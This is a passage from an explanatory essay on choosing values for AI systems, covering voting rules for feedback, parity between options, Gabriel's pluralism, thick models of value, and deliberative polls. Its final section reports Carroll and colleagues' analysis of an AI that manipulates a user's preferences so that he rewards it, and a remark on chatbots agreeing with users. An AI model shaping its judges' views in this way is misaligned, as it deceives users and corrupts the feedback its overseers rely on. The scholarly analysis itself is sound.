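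Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the rule openly instead of inheriting one from the training method. For example, a jury could rank each set of responses, and a stated voting rule could combine the rankings before the reward model learns from them. They expect this to make systems fairer, improve accuracy on factual questions, and win wider acceptance. Researchers could test the last two claims and measure how often majorities of real annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys proofs of when existing training methods break particular conditions.

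None of this determines which condition to give up. The company could hold a vote on the voting rule, but it would need a rule for that vote too. In practice, this regress may end quickly, because people who disagree about the list can still agree on a fair way to decide. That agreement would be a shared value choice, and the company could use a survey to discover it but not to justify it.

### Options on a par

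Voting rules and weights both assume that one option is better than another, worse than it, or equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that there is a fourth possibility, which she calls parity.

Suppose a novice shows a chatbot a weak poem, and it can reply with honest criticism or with encouragement. Someone might judge that neither reply is better. Correcting a typing error in the criticism would clearly improve it, but wouldn't make it better than the encouragement. So the original replies weren't equally good, because if they had been, any improvement to the criticism would have made it the better reply. Numerical scores can't represent this, because the original replies would need the same score, and the corrected criticism would then have to score higher than the encouragement.

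Chang argues that the replies can still be compared, using a chain of examples. Mozart was a better artist than a certain hopeless painter, so those two can be compared. A series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could run from the hopeless painter to Michelangelo. It would be strange if one small improvement made a painter impossible to compare with Mozart, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equal.

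If Chang is right, we can't rank the two replies by collecting more data, because there is no hidden ranking to discover. Her critics suggest instead that the person judging the replies may not know which is better, in which case evidence might help, or that "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, with no fact about where it starts to apply. An experiment could show how often people still refuse to choose after one reply is slightly improved, but we would expect some refusals under all three explanations.

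In later work, Chang suggests that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to pursue it. That makes sense for someone choosing a career, but a company that commits its chatbot to criticism is choosing for other people, who might have committed themselves differently. The company could instead let each user choose.

An engineer can allow for parity by using a range of weights and ranking one option above another only if every weight in the range agrees with that ranking. For the household robot, suppose the penalty for a broken plate could reasonably be anything from 5 to 8, and carrying plates singly is worth 2.0. If the robot drops 5% of stacks, stacking is worth between 1.7 and 2.3, so neither method ranks above the other. If it drops 10%, stacking is worth at most 1.1, so carrying plates singly is better at every penalty in the range.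 If it drops 1%, stacking is better at every penalty in the range. Evidence about the drop rate can therefore settle many choices even when nobody can settle the penalty.

### Loading the values later

If engineers can keep weights in a separate file, perhaps they can build the system now and leave these questions to others. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis", the view that researchers can solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets them load any system of values afterwards. Some of its supporters also think the philosophical work can wait.

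X's separate file of weights shows that this works for some objectives, but Gabriel doubts that it works in general. Reinforcement learning suits moral theories based on maximising something, so the choice of training method may already favour those theories. Kantian and contractualist theories would require an agent to understand what a reason is and to ask, for example, which principles people could reasonably accept. Someone who had built only a maximiser might be unable to make it follow such a theory later.

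Engineers who have an AI learn values from examples still have to choose whose examples to use, so they can't postpone the question this way either. But Gabriel thinks openness to different values is a good design goal, provided developers deliberately work towards it.

Gabriel also argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Following John Rawls, he argues that people hold many reasonable but conflicting views about how to live. Even someone who had found the truth about morality probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument. One way to find such principles is by voting. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and might want it to benefit the worst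 off.

A third way is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights, even if they have different reasons for accepting them. Evidence can help identify these principles. Gabriel describes a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents that found them converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these words meant and how to apply them, and few came from Africa or South America. A survey can count how many people endorse "fairness", but those people may mean different things by it.

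Edelman and colleagues think the problem begins with how developers write values down. Preferences record what someone chose but not why, and written principles can be read in too many ways. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would give values a definite structure without dictating which values people hold. They compare this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but not what people say.

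The proposal groups such structures into four kinds. A model could restrict what a value can be about, tie it to a real social practice, test whether it serves some basic function, or require it to improve on another value. For example, Klingefjord and others used a language model to interview people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. In the interviews, people described what they would pay attention to when choosing how to answer, such as whether the reply was supportive. Asking for preferences might have split them into two opposing camps, and asking for principles might have produced slogans such as "pro-choice" and "pro-life".

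The proposal could reduce disagreement when people with opposite slogans care about similar things, but it may also leave out a real disagreement between them. Someone who says "pro-life" may mean that abortion is wrong, and a system that records only her wish for a supportive reply would omit her main point. Developers could test for this by showing people the recorded value and asking whether anything important is missing. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few exist. The proposal also conflicts with the simple thesis, because engineers would have to decide what a value is before they could load any.

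### Whether informed people converge

Feigl claimed only that a dispute about ends might remain even with complete information. How often this happens is partly an empirical question, and deliberative polls come closer to answering it than ordinary surveys do. James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss proposals in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey the same people again.

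*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) combines four American polls from 2019 to 2023 on taxes and benefits (523 participants), climate and energy (962), democratic reform (582) and AI chatbots (393). Participants moved slightly closer together. Across the proposals, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the standard deviation of participants' answers fell by 0.13.

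The narrowing doesn't show that anyone's values changed. One proposal was to give every adult $1,000 a month, and people's views on it depend on what they think it would do to prices and jobs. To separate changes in values from changes in predictions, researchers could ask participants before and after the discussion what they expected each policy to do. If people whose predictions stayed the same still moved closer together, something other than their predictions must have changed.

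The poll on chatbots was part of a forum that Meta and Stanford held in October 2023 in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. According to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, a net change of about 18 people. Later forums covered more specific choices. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa broadly supported personalised AI agents. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

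Some opinions are harder to change. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that only 30% of participants at a Taiwanese event on AI governance changed their view on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market. That question involves what people want from an economy as well as what they expect AI to do.

Opinions can also converge for bad reasons, such as wanting to fit in. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found that support for a proposal during discussion predicted how the group's opinion later shifted. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when their arguments were new. This suggests that participants respond to reasons, though a confident speaker might both argue well and put pressure on the others. Goyal and colleagues also point out that who agrees with whom can change even when the amount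 of disagreement stays the same.

A deliberative poll resembles a practical version of Railton's test, and some of the same objections apply. Hewitt and colleagues concede that the experts who write the briefing materials must choose what to include. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that the result is what the public would think under better conditions, not what it does think, and that organisers limit the options in advance. Participants also have only a few days. Railton can therefore attribute any remaining disagreement to incomplete information, while Stevenson can say that any agreement arose because participants' attitudes depended on beliefs they have now corrected. This makes the polls better evidence about how much disagreement a developer can expect information to remove than about which philosopher is right.

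Simulating the participants would be cheaper, but it doesn't yet work well. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built AI agents from the survey records of people in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the real participants' starting opinions nor the later changes in those opinions. They were not consistently more accurate when they debated than when each reasoned alone.

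Talking to a chatbot also has different effects from talking to other citizens. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six language models about either the proposals from the four polls or, as a control, travel. On average, the policy conversations moved opinion in similar directions to the polls, and the travel conversations did not. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same. This may be because chatbots tend to agree with their users, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

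### When the system changes its judges

A chatbot that can change people's opinions can also change their opinion of the chatbot. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Bob's original self scores the first one at −100, and his new self scores each later one at +100. Showing him none scores 0. Showing him one at every step therefore totals 0 over two steps and +100 over three, so over three steps a system that maximises the total of Bob's scores at each moment will convert him.

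Even if the developer could predict exactly how Bob would react and how satisfied he would be afterwards, she would still have to decide whether to use the preferences he has now or the ones the AI would give him. No policy is best by both sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous, and they compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

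| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | The AI can do anything that wins her final approval |
| The person at the start | She can't change her mind |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't aim to help her improve on that |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
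| The person right now, ignoring the future | The AI may offer clickbait that she later regrets |
| One version of her that the developer selects | The developer has to justify the selection |
| Every version of her, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Another problem with relying on the person's initial preferences is that satisfying them can make the person unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike a poet's life. An AI that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he became.

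Railton's fully informed self belongs in the row where the developer selects one version of the person. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this if she selects well, but they count the selection as a value choice. The pragmatists' test has a more serious problem. If the company asks Bob after six months whether he is happy with the AI, he will say yes, because the AI has changed the standard he judges it by.

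Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same scores as in the conspiracy example could describe influence that people would welcome. For example, Bob might be afraid of water and hate the idea of swimming lessons, but love swimming once he had learned. Most people would judge the two cases differently, so something besides Bob's preferences must matter to them.

One difference is how the AI changes Bob's mind. A developer can check whether the AI told him the truth and whether he knew what it was trying to do. *DeliberationBench* makes a similar check by comparing a chatbot's influence with the effect of deliberative polls, which give people balanced information and have them discuss it. Hewitt and colleagues don't recommend training models to match the polls, because a model could lead people to the same opinions by worse means, or sometimes have a better influence than the poll.

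Even a good process can leave room for an AI to steer people's opinions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who used an AI to prepare for a discussion converged more during it than people in the other groups. Their opinions didn't shift further overall than the others' did, which suggests the AI hadn't pushed them in a particular direction. But the researchers declined to treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself.

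Evidence about the process can therefore rule out some forms of influence that nearly everyone rejects, such as lying to Bob, but it can't establish how much honest persuasion he should have to put up with. The developer could ask him before he starts using the AI, when it hasn't yet influenced his answer, but she would then be giving his earlier views priority over his later ones.
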